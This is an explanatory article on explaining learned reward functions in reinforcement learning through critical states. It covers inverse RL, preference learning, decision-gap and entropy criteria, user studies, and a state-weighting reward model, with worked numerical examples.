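# Critical states as sample-based explanations of learned reward functions

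## Learned reward functions and why they need explaining

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number. An engineer can write that rule down for a board game, but nobody quite knows how to do so for driving in traffic, so researchers often train a neural network to infer the rule from what people do or prefer. The learned reward function is usually a set of numerical weights that no one can read. One way to explain it is to show a person its critical states, the few situations that matter most to the learned reward. An explanation made of selected cases like these is called a sample-based explanation.

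### The basic terms, on a freeway ramp

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a self-driving car merging into dense freeway traffic. The state is the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it at one moment. The actions are what the car can do next, such as braking or accelerating. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, here from the top of the ramp until the car is in the lane.

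The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

The action value Q(s, a) is the car's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q is easy to confuse with reward, but braking early on the ramp may earn no immediate reward and still have a high Q because it opens up a gap further on. So the car's action in a state with no reward can still determine whether the merge succeeds.

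Writing the reward by hand is harder than it looks. For a car merging into a lane, Arora and Doshi sketch a rule that gives a reward of +1 when an action brings the car's speed closer to that of the car already in the lane, and −1 when it does the opposite. The rule leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting off the one behind, each of which needs another term and more tuning.

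### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to produce behaviour. IRL's input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories from the person or agent whose reward the learner wants to infer.

Arora and Doshi argue that a reward function transfers better to changed conditions than a policy copied from the driver's actions. A small change in how the environment responds can make the copied policy useless, while the reward function's criteria for a good merge still apply.

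People are not perfect drivers, though, and the learner has to allow for that. Some older methods required the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the standard objection: real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes plainly suboptimal. The usual remedy is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It gives every trajectory τ a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ):

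P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (The formula is exact when actions have fixed outcomes and approximate when outcomes are random.) Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and three extra units about 20 times. A clumsy merge is therefore improbable but still possible. The algorithm learns the reward by adjusting the reward function's parameters to make the observed demonstrations as probable as possible. The method is named after the principle behind the formula, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the fewest added assumptions, among all those that reproduce the measured features of the demonstrations.

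Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, each treated as a state. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 simple counts, such as miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. Routes predicted from it shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The team could also show the learned reward in a small chart, with penalties in seconds for features such as a hard left turn or a mile of local road. A reward like that can be explained without a special method, but explaining it becomes difficult when a neural network replaces the 22 counts.

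### Learning a reward from preferences

Many tasks are easier to judge than to perform. Few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts was better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a neural reward function to the answers. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

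The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))]

Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance and a lead of three gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in ratings predicts who is likely to win. Training raises the predicted probability of the answers people gave. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious.

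The two formulas look alike because both kinds of data can be treated as a choice that roughly maximises a hidden reward, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) do in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. A person making a comparison chooses between two trajectories, while a person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses among all the trajectories they could have produced. In both cases, the probability of a choice is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' rewards. This is why researchers commonly count learning from ranked trajectories as IRL. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) do so in the title of *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, extend the label to the preference-based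 training of language models. However, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tie IRL to demonstrations and cover preferences under a separate heading. The broader sense is more useful for explanation, because both methods can produce the same kind of unreadable network.

Types of data differ in which rewards they can rule out. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the possible rewards put different weights on avoiding the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching the goal. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, that rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good. The comparison gives no information about the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of walking round the rug to the goal also rules out rewards under which the goal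 is bad, since the person could have stopped short of it, and rewards under which a dirty rug is good, since the person could have grazed the edge.

One demonstration can give as much information as several comparisons, provided the person really was choosing among all the alternatives the learner considers. The learner has to assume what those alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inference worse. Learning from demonstrations also depends on the demonstrator's skill, because the learner looks for a reward under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal. Rankings include bad trajectories labelled as worse, which can help the learner infer a reward that favours behaviour better than the best example. Agents that Brown and colleagues trained from ranked demonstrations often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

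### A reward can fit the data and still be wrong

Neither kind of data identifies a single reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Any ranked pair with a clear winner rules out the zero reward, as Brown and colleagues point out, but many others remain. For example, if a driver always merges behind a truck, a reward for large gaps, low speed or being near trucks would fit. These rewards can be told apart only on a road where the slow vehicle with the large gap behind it is not a truck, and the recordings may not include such a road. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since some changes to a reward leave the best behaviour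 unchanged, but the rest is not. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) notes that reward learning does not consistently extract the correct reward, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) cites studies in which the reward models behind language models relied on superficial features with little bearing on the quality of an answer. In the truck example, a wrong reward could fit the training data well, so someone has to examine what the reward responds to.

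### What to explain, and with what

Most work on explaining reinforcement learning has focused on the policy rather than the reward. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines a complete policy explanation as a human-readable function that returns the agent's action for every state, and uses a decision tree in its experiment. For the merging car, one branch might read "if the gap is under 20 metres, brake". This describes what the car does, but not whether it brakes for the gap or for the truck, so it leaves open what the car would do on a different road. An explanation of the reward describes what the car was trained to pursue.

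Far more papers explain an agent's behavior than its reward function. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action, with no separate category for the reward. Yu and colleagues list interpreting reward models as a direction for future work.

Explaining an agent's behaviour can overlap with explaining its reward. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, count demonstrations of an agent's behaviour and displays of its important states as ways of explaining its reward. This is reasonable if the agent maximises the reward well. If it does not, a viewer may mistake a failure of training for a flaw in the reward, or the reverse.

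The form of the explanation is a separate choice. One option is to explain the reward through features, either by listing the quantities that enter it with their weights, as with the taxi drivers, or by drawing a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Sanneman and Shah give three reasons why simply displaying the reward function can fail. There may be too many features to hold in mind at once. The features may mean nothing to a person, as is normal in deep learning. And a person may understand every weight but still be unable to work out the resulting behaviour.

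A learned reward function can also be explained with rules, for instance by expressing it as a decision tree. Rules are precise where they work, but Zhang and Kashima (2023) note in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* that tree-structured rewards do not scale to complex tasks with high-dimensional inputs.

The remaining option is to explain the reward function with samples, which are actual states or trajectories shown with the rewards they receive. Wehner and colleagues show pairs of trajectories, an original and an altered version, each with its reward. Samples don't require named features, so they suit video games and camera images, but the viewer has to generalise from them.

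### Why random samples explain little

The easiest way to get samples is to draw them at random from the training data, but this works badly for most tasks. Zhang and Kashima give the example of an agent that has to find its way through a maze. The paths that lead to the goal are the informative ones, but a random draw will probably land on a path that leads to a dead end. If 2% of states matter to a task, ten random picks will miss all of them about 82% of the time. Saliency maps have the same problem, since someone has to choose which images to make them for.

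Zhang and Kashima also offer experimental evidence. They took expert recordings of four simulated walking and running robots, deleted state-action pairs at random, and trained new agents to imitate what was left. With 40% of the data gone, the agents for three of the robots performed as well as before, and the agent for the fourth performed about 10% worse. They conclude that randomly sampled states are likely to be irrelevant to the task, which is a bit stronger than the result supports. A running robot repeats its stride, so a random 60% of the recording still contains every phase of the stride many times. A state can be essential and still have so many near-copies that deleting some of them does no harm. The experiment therefore shows that the typical recorded state is dispensable, because it is either irrelevant or redundant. The practical consequence is much the same in both cases for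 someone who has time to look at only ten pictures.

The states therefore have to be chosen, and the rule that chooses them becomes part of the explanation. Unlike a random sample, a selected one reflects the selection rule and may not resemble the data it came from. The rule might pick states where one wrong action has serious consequences, or states that contribute heavily to the learned return, and these may not be the same states. Which states should a person be shown, and what can that person justifiably conclude about the reward from them?

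## States where the choice of action matters

The oldest way to pick important states is to look for those where a wrong action would lead to a much worse outcome for the agent. On an empty road, a car can speed up or slow down slightly with little effect. When the car in front brakes hard, only a few actions avoid a crash. Several formulas measure how much the choice of action matters, and they don't always pick the same states.

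### From giving advice to showing highlights

The idea came from teaching. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had one trained program coach another at Pac-Man. The teacher could suggest a move only 1,000 times, roughly half the number of steps in a single well-played game, so it needed a rule for when to give advice. Torrey and Taylor scored each state by the difference between its best and worst actions:

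I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If every move from a state leads to the same expected return, the state's score I(s) is zero and advice there is wasted. When teacher and student had the same design, students learned slightly but consistently faster if the teacher saved its advice for high-scoring states than if it gave it all at the start.

The formula goes back to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it to estimate a learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the teacher's fully trained values, which they considered a better guide to a state's importance. The same number can therefore reflect the task or the agent's understanding of it, depending on how accurate the values are.

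Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the formula to choose which moments of an agent's behavior to show people. Their algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games, computes I(s) at every step and keeps the five highest-scoring moments. Each is shown in a video clip of 40 consecutive states, so viewers see what led up to the choice and what followed.

To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They showed 40 people clips of two agents at a time and paid a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with highlights as with clips from the beginning of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the middle agent with the best one. Random clips were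 enough to tell the best agent from the worst, and the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any clips.

The highest-scoring moments in a game can be nearly identical. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a second version of their method, in which a new state can replace only the most similar state already in the summary, and only if it scores higher. In a study with 48 people, this version raised the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents about fourfold. It made no significant difference for the other pairs.

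People's confidence didn't reliably reflect how well they did. In the comparison where viewers did clearly better with highlights than with random clips, they felt no more confident with the highlights. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

### Entropy and the decision gap

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, offer two definitions of a critical state. One uses the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold t:

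H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. If four actions have a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 1.39. If one action has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. Low entropy means the policy strongly prefers a few actions.

The other definition uses the decision gap, which is the value of the best action minus the average value of all the actions:

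max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The gap is the expected loss from choosing one action at random and then going back to the policy. It differs from the HIGHLIGHTS formula only in replacing the worst action with the average one, but that can change which states come out on top. Suppose the merging car has four possible actions, and each has a value of 10 if it is safe and 0 if it causes a crash:

| Situation | Best minus worst | Best minus average (decision gap) | Best minus second-best |
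|---|---|---|---|
| Three safe actions, one crash | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Two safe actions, two crashes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| One safe action, three crashes | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

Subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's value gives all three situations the same score, and there is some way to hit the barrier on almost every stretch of road. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their formula may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

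*I Don't Think So*, a 2021 paper on summarising where two agents disagree, uses the value of the best action minus that of the second-best as its baseline. This measure has the opposite weakness. If the actions are finely divided steering angles, it is small even in an emergency, because the best angle and its neighbour have nearly the same value. The decision gap avoids both extremes, though it still depends on which actions the designer includes in the average.

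Huang and colleagues found the decision gap more reliable than entropy in practice. They trained their policies with an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as performance, and a policy can earn the reward for randomness without behaving randomly. Their example is action clipping, in which a simulator cuts an oversized command back to the permitted maximum. A policy could then have high entropy but fixed behaviour, because it could spread its probability over many oversized steering commands that all turn the wheel equally far.

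Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces a nearly deterministic policy, meaning one that almost always takes the same action in a given state. The entropy of such a policy is close to zero everywhere, so every state counts as critical by the entropy measure, even driving on an empty road. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning avoids this by adding α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Acting randomly then increases the total reward wherever the choice of action makes little difference.

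An ideal policy trained this way chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), the same exponential rule that links choices to rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. If an action's Q-value is 3 higher than that of its only alternative, raising α from 1 to 10 cuts the chance that the policy picks it from 95% to 57%. The policy's entropy in a state, and therefore how critical the state appears, depends partly on α, which an engineer sets.

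### Reducing 10,000 states to ten

For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. They divided the range of steering commands into 200 values, let each policy drive for 10,000 timesteps, and computed the decision gap at every step. They kept the 1,000 states (10%) with the largest gaps.

Many of those states were likely to be near-duplicates, so the team grouped them into ten clusters by the similarity of their activity in the policy network's last hidden layer. In that layer, the network's representation of the scene is most closely tied to its choice of action. From each cluster, they showed the state with the largest gap and what the policy did there.

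This procedure replaces the threshold t with a fixed 10% quota, so every policy yields ten critical states, even one for which few choices matter. The clusters come from the policy's representation, so two situations that look different to a person may share a cluster if the network represents them similarly. The viewer then sees only one of them.

### What people learned in Pong

Before testing real policies, Huang and colleagues checked how people react to different kinds of error in a set of critical states. They used Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The paddle's position matters when the ball is about to reach it but hardly matters when the ball is moving away.

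The researchers assigned 72 people to six conditions. In five of them, participants saw a set of critical states assembled by hand. One set was correct, another lacked a state it should have had, two contained a state that didn't belong (one a milder case than the other), and one included a critical state in which the policy took the wrong action. The sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy won 95% of the time. Participants then rated their trust in the policy and decided whether they would take over from it in each of six game situations.

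A wrong action lowered all three ratings: trust, willingness to deploy the policy, and the belief that it could manage without help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing and spurious critical states did not lower them significantly. People in those groups tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

Wrong actions probably stood out because a viewer can see one in a single picture. To notice a missing state, a viewer has to remember what ought to be there and realise that no picture shows it. With about 12 people in each condition, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Even among those who saw the correct set, almost half took control in a critical situation that the policy could handle.

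### What people learned about two drivers

The driving study had 60 participants and two policies. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 timesteps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640, about 9% more often. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer and kept coming up behind slower vehicles. The crash rates were therefore similar, even though the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Two of the less trained policy's ten critical states were also spurious.

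Every participant assessed both policies. A third saw the ten critical states of each, another third saw ten random states of each, and the rest watched each policy drive for a minute. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations, seven of which were critical.

Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made that distinction. People who saw critical states also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant. They did agree significantly more with its choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

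Seeing pictures of critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but it also made them more willing to leave either policy in charge. Across the seven critical situations, participants who had seen the pictures were less likely to take control than those in the other two groups. This was also true for the worse policy, which failed in at least two of the seven situations and still needed supervision.

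Huang and colleagues leave open whether to trust a policy that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect not, because such a policy probably hasn't understood the task and will fail in situations absent from its training. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. An odd state might also appear because the quota had to be filled, or because the estimated values are wrong in a place where the policy still acts correctly. A sensible next step would be to put the policy in variations of the odd state and see whether it fails.

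### Tests and revisions since 2025

Recent work, mostly on training, supports the premise that few choices matter. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined language models that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they resampled the model's next action, let it finish the task and measured how much the final reward varied. The standard deviation was close to zero in more than half of the states and above 0.4 in about 10%. Models trained with a focus on the critical states answered more accurately than models trained with a standard method, and were updated on 72% fewer actions.

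Shen and colleagues also found that critical states had higher entropy than the others, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' rule. The difference probably comes from the agents and the measures. Huang's driving policies earned a bonus for acting randomly where it was harmless, so low entropy was a sign that the choice of action mattered. Shen's search agents had no such bonus, and their entropy was high when several searches looked promising but only some would lead to the answer.

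Shen's measure also counts only actions that the agent might take. If an agent always brakes at a red light, resampling its action changes nothing, so the state scores zero no matter how bad the alternatives are. Huang's entropy rule gives the same state the highest possible criticality. Low entropy is therefore not a useful general sign of importance unless we know how the agent was trained.

The decision gap depends on the accuracy of the value estimates. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests a learned value estimator on pairs of actions by trying each action and continuing from there. When the gap between the estimated values was in the lower half, the estimator ranked the actions correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When the gap was in the top quarter, it was right 71% of the time. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since the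 researchers judged each action by only three continuations. The higher accuracy at large gaps is a good reason to show only the states with the largest gaps, but the estimates will still rank the actions wrongly in some of those states.

F, Jay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Know your Trajectory* that a large gap does not mean the agent is making progress toward its goal. They multiply the best-minus-worst gap by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then average the result over a trajectory. In a simulated Moon landing, the five trajectories ranked highest by the gap alone all ran to the 1,000-step time limit and earned 117 points on average. The five ranked highest by the revised score averaged 319 steps and 207 points. In a simpler task, swinging up a jointed arm, the top trajectories under the two scores were of almost the same quality.

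The revised score is better at finding successful behaviour because it includes expected success. It is less clearly better at finding faults. For example, a lander that hovers until time runs out may face a series of consequential choices, and someone checking the agent would want to see that.

Choosing examples by their consequences also helps people compare two versions of an agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked 280 people to correct an agent in a grid world and then judge whether an update had improved it. One group saw the old and new versions on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, and another saw them on the board the participants had just given feedback on. When the update had made the agent worse overall, the first group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the second. Satisfaction with the explanations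 did not differ significantly.

However, choosing the board relied on a known scoring rule. Someone checking a learned reward has no such rule, because the reward itself is in doubt.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with written summaries and found a similar split between preference and performance. Three quarters of the 192 participants preferred the text, but it did not make participants significantly better at recognising the agent.

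### Which choices matter, but not why

In these studies, the viewer judges an agent's behaviour. Saulières therefore lists critical states as a way to summarise a policy, and notes that their definition varies across the eight works in that group. Inferring the reward from these states is harder, because different rewards can produce the same decision gap in every state.

Suppose one reward gives the merging car 10 points for completing the merge and nothing before that. Another gives up to 9 points in instalments as the car moves along the ramp, takes them back if the merge fails, and gives the remainder on completion. With no discounting, a successful merge earns 10 points under either reward and a failed one earns nothing. Partway along the ramp, the car has already collected some of the instalments, so the values under the two rewards differ by that amount:

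Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) stands for the partial rewards collected so far. It is the same for every action, so it cancels out when we subtract the average action value from the best. Both reward functions would therefore select the same ten pictures, although one gives reward for every metre of progress and the other only at the end of the merge.

That ambiguity is harmless, because both rewards favour the same behaviour. The driver who always merges behind a truck is more worrying. If large gaps and trucks always occur together, a reward for large gaps can also give the same values as a reward for trucks. Whichever reward was learned, the viewer sees a car pulling in behind a truck at a moment when the choice matters.

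Sometimes a viewer can guess the reward because it is close to the critical state. In a Pac-Man example in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pac-Man is right next to food in the states with the largest best-minus-worst gaps. But a large gap can mean that something nearby is either very good or very bad, so the viewer also has to see which action the agent takes.

A critical state can come long before the reward. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where a change in the policy would improve performance most. In its key-and-door task, one such state is where the agent picks up the key. Someone who saw only that state might conclude that the agent is rewarded for collecting keys.

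One remedy is to show where an action's value comes from. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward decomposition, which splits that value into contributions from separate parts of the reward, such as speed and safety. Reward decomposition needs a reward that already has meaningful parts, which a single neural network trained on preferences usually lacks.

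F and colleagues suggest inferring a reward from observed behaviour and then running their importance analysis on it. That would connect the critical states to a learned reward, but someone would still have to train a policy or value function on that reward before there were any gaps to measure. This extra step can change which states appear critical. In Huang's driving study, both policies were trained on the same reward function, for forward progress, smooth steering and distance from other cars, but their critical states differed, and the spurious ones appeared only in the policy with less training. A viewer who took those states as evidence about the reward would have blamed the reward for a fault in the training.

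## Learning a weight for each state together with the reward

We can keep an agent's training from distorting the explanation by looking for important states in the reward model itself, without first training an agent on the reward. Zhang and Kashima train a single model on ranked pairs of trajectories to learn both a reward for each state and a weight for how much that state counts. The states with the largest weights are the ones to show a person.

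The method assumes that people's preferences between long trajectories depend on only a few states in each. The main example is BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player steers a spacecraft and shoots at enemy ships. The score depends mostly on frames with an enemy nearby rather than frames of empty space.

### From states to a preference

The model starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each state s into a list of numbers, its code e(s). A weighting network reads the code and outputs one number, the state weight w(s). The model multiplies each code by its weight and adds up the results over the whole trajectory τ, which gives the trajectory vector:

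c(τ) = Σ w(s) e(s)

The return is the inner product of this vector with a reward vector θ. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up.) The model learns θ too, and uses the same one for every state:

G(τ) = θ · c(τ)

Since the trajectory vector is a sum, the return splits into one piece per state, and that piece is the state's reward:

R(s) = w(s) × (θ · e(s))

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the returns of two trajectories into a predicted preference. The reward depends only on the state, although Zhang and Kashima consider it straightforward to include actions.

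The arithmetic is easiest to follow when each code is a single number. Suppose the reward vector is 2 and the model has learned these values for BeamRider:

| State | Code | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy near | 1 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |
| Life lost | −1 | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 × (−1) = −1.8 |
| Open space | any | 0 | 0 |

Two segments are open space except for one state each. The first contains an enemy-near state, so its return is 1.6, and the second contains a life-lost state, so its return is −1.8. The difference is 3.4, so the model predicts a probability of about 0.97 that a person will prefer the first segment.

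A weight can be negative. For example, a weight of −0.8 with a code of −1 would give the same reward as the first row. Zhang and Kashima therefore measure importance by the weight's absolute value. The life-lost state then ranks first, the enemy-near state ranks second, and open space is excluded. The ranking mixes good states with bad ones, so a viewer also needs to see each state's reward.

### Two penalties, raised gradually

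If the model only had to predict preferences, it could spread small weights over every frame. Zhang and Kashima discourage this with two penalties:

L = L_ce + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L_ce is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded answers. The penalties, with M standing for the number of ranked pairs, are:

L₁ = (1/M) Σ |w(s)|

L₂ = (1/M) Σ (w(sₜ) − w(sₜ₊₁))²

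The sums run over all the states, or all the neighbouring states, in both segments of every pair. L₁ penalises every nonzero weight, so a state keeps its weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. In the example, if each event falls in the middle of its segment, L₁ is 1.7 and L₂ is 2.9. With both λs at 0.01, the penalties add 0.046 to a cross-entropy of 0.033, for a total of 0.079. Setting every weight to zero would remove the penalties, but the predictions would be no better than chance and the cross-entropy would rise to 0.69.

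L₂ is included because important events, such as an enemy ship approaching, usually last several frames. A single frame with a weight of 0.8 between two zeros adds 1.28 to L₂. Weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 between two zeros add only 0.64, though L₁ doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. A frame can therefore get some of its weight just from being next to an important one, and a highlighted frame may come slightly before or after the event that matters. Zhang and Kashima note that other versions of L₂ may suit other tasks. For instance, with absolute differences instead of squares, both patterns would add the same amount to L₂, which would be better for events that start suddenly.

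The values of λ₁ and λ₂ set how sparse the weights are. Zhang and Kashima tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, using 10% of the preferences for validation. They found that applying the penalties at full strength from the start drove most weights almost to zero. They suggest this happens because an untrained weighting network already outputs numbers close to zero, and the penalties then keep them there.

Early in training, L₁ can outweigh the preference data. The data push up the weight of a state in the preferred segment with a force of (1 − P) × (θ · e(s)), where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded answer. At the start, P is about 0.5 and the untrained θ · e(s) is small. If θ · e(s) is 0.01, the force is 0.005. L₁ pulls the weight towards zero with a constant force of λ₁, however small the weight is, so even a λ₁ of 0.01 is stronger. Once the model has learned a θ ·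 e(s) of about 2 for an enemy, the same P would produce a force of 1, a hundred times the pull of L₁.

Zhang and Kashima therefore start with small values of λ₁ and λ₂ and increase them linearly to their final values. The model first learns what predicts the preferences and then has to drop the states that aren't needed for the prediction.

### The same rewards with a different order of importance

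The preference data don't determine a state's weight, although it is easy to read the weight as a fact about the state. Tripling the life-lost state's code from −1 to −3 and dividing its weight by three, from 0.9 to 0.3, leaves its reward at 2 × 0.3 × (−3) = −1.8. All rewards, returns and predicted preferences stay the same, but the enemy-near state, with a weight of 0.8, becomes the most important one. This follows from the equations and is not a finding of Zhang and Kashima's.

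The change lowers both penalties, L₁ from 1.7 to 1.1 and L₂ from 2.9 to about 1.5, and the loss contains no term that limits the size of the codes. In principle, the model could multiply every code by 1,000 and divide every weight by 1,000, which would bring both penalties close to zero. Real training stops long before that, and a network can't always change one state's code without changing the codes of similar states. The ranking is therefore not necessarily arbitrary, but it depends partly on how the network was initialized and when training ended.

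With longer codes, a state can have a large weight and no reward. If the reward vector is (2, 0) and a state's code is (0, 1), their inner product is zero whatever the weight. L₁ discourages such a weight because it doesn't help with prediction, but L₂ may keep it large if the neighbouring frames have large weights.

There is also no true weight to compare the learned one with. Zhang and Kashima generated their preference labels by computer, using a Bradley-Terry model applied to the environments' own rewards. That model counts every state equally, so a state matters more only if its reward is larger. The weights describe how the learned model divides each reward between a weight and a code, a division that does not exist in the data.

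A simple fix would be to force every code to have length 1, so that none could be tripled. In the one-dimensional example, every code would then be 1 or −1, and ranking states by weight would be the same as ranking them by the size of their reward. With codes of more than one dimension, the two rankings could differ, depending on the angle between each code and the reward vector. An easier option is to train the model several times from different random starting points and check whether the same states rank highest. Zhang and Kashima's removal test, which deleted highly weighted states from expert recordings, gives some evidence that the weights are informative in practice.

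### Ranking states by the size of their reward

The obvious alternative is to ignore the weights and rank states by the absolute value of R(s). Rescaling a code doesn't affect this ranking, but adding a constant does. Suppose the model gives every state 2 extra points. Two segments of 60 states each gain 120 points, the difference between them is still 3.4, and the predicted preference is still 0.97. The order of the states changes completely:

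| State | Weight | Weight after rescaling | Reward | Reward plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy near | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Life lost | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Open space | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Open space now ranks above losing a life. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal this, and all of Zhang and Kashima's segments had 60 states. Comparing a segment of 60 states with one of 50 would help, because the constant adds 20 more points to the longer one. The constant can also affect behaviour. In a game that ends when the player dies, 2 extra points per frame reward staying alive, even if the player does nothing useful.

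Sparsity helps determine the constant. A state with a weight of zero has a reward of zero, so open space can't be worth 2 points unless it also has a weight. Suppose again that every code is 1 or −1, and that the two 60-state segments contain 118 frames of open space in total. Before the shift, the weights add up to 1.7. After it, each frame of open space needs a weight of 1, and the total is 119.9. L₁ therefore strongly favours giving open space a reward of zero.

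More generally, with codes of fixed size in one dimension, L₁ is smallest when the median reward is zero. If more than half the frames have the same reward, that reward becomes the zero point, and the important states are those whose reward differs from it. This definition of importance makes sense in BeamRider, but less so for a running robot that earns reward for its speed at every step. The zero point would then be the reward for a middling speed, and frames of ordinary running would look unimportant even though they also earn reward. Zhang and Kashima acknowledge that their sparsity assumption may need revision when the true reward is dense, meaning that most states earn some reward.

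The penalty gives only limited help because it acts on the weights and not on the rewards. A model with very large codes could give open space 2 points and incur little penalty. Fixing the size of the codes would therefore make the weights and the zero point easier to trust.

### Comparing good and bad demonstrations

Other researchers choose the important states before they learn the reward. Hwang, Cheng and Jiang (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based on Critical State*, compare a good demonstration with a bad one, which can be random driving or a deliberate failure. For each state they work out the share of visits that came from the good demonstration, p_G, and from the bad one, p_B, and compute:

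f(s) = −p_G log₂ p_G − p_B log₂ p_B

The score is 1 if both demonstrations visited the state equally often and 0 if only one visited it. States with a low score are critical, because the agent should probably seek them out or avoid them. With a threshold of 0.6, a state qualifies if about 85% or more of its visits came from the same demonstration. A second rule selects states that both demonstrations visited but in which they took different actions. The learner then fits a reward that is a weighted sum over only the selected states.

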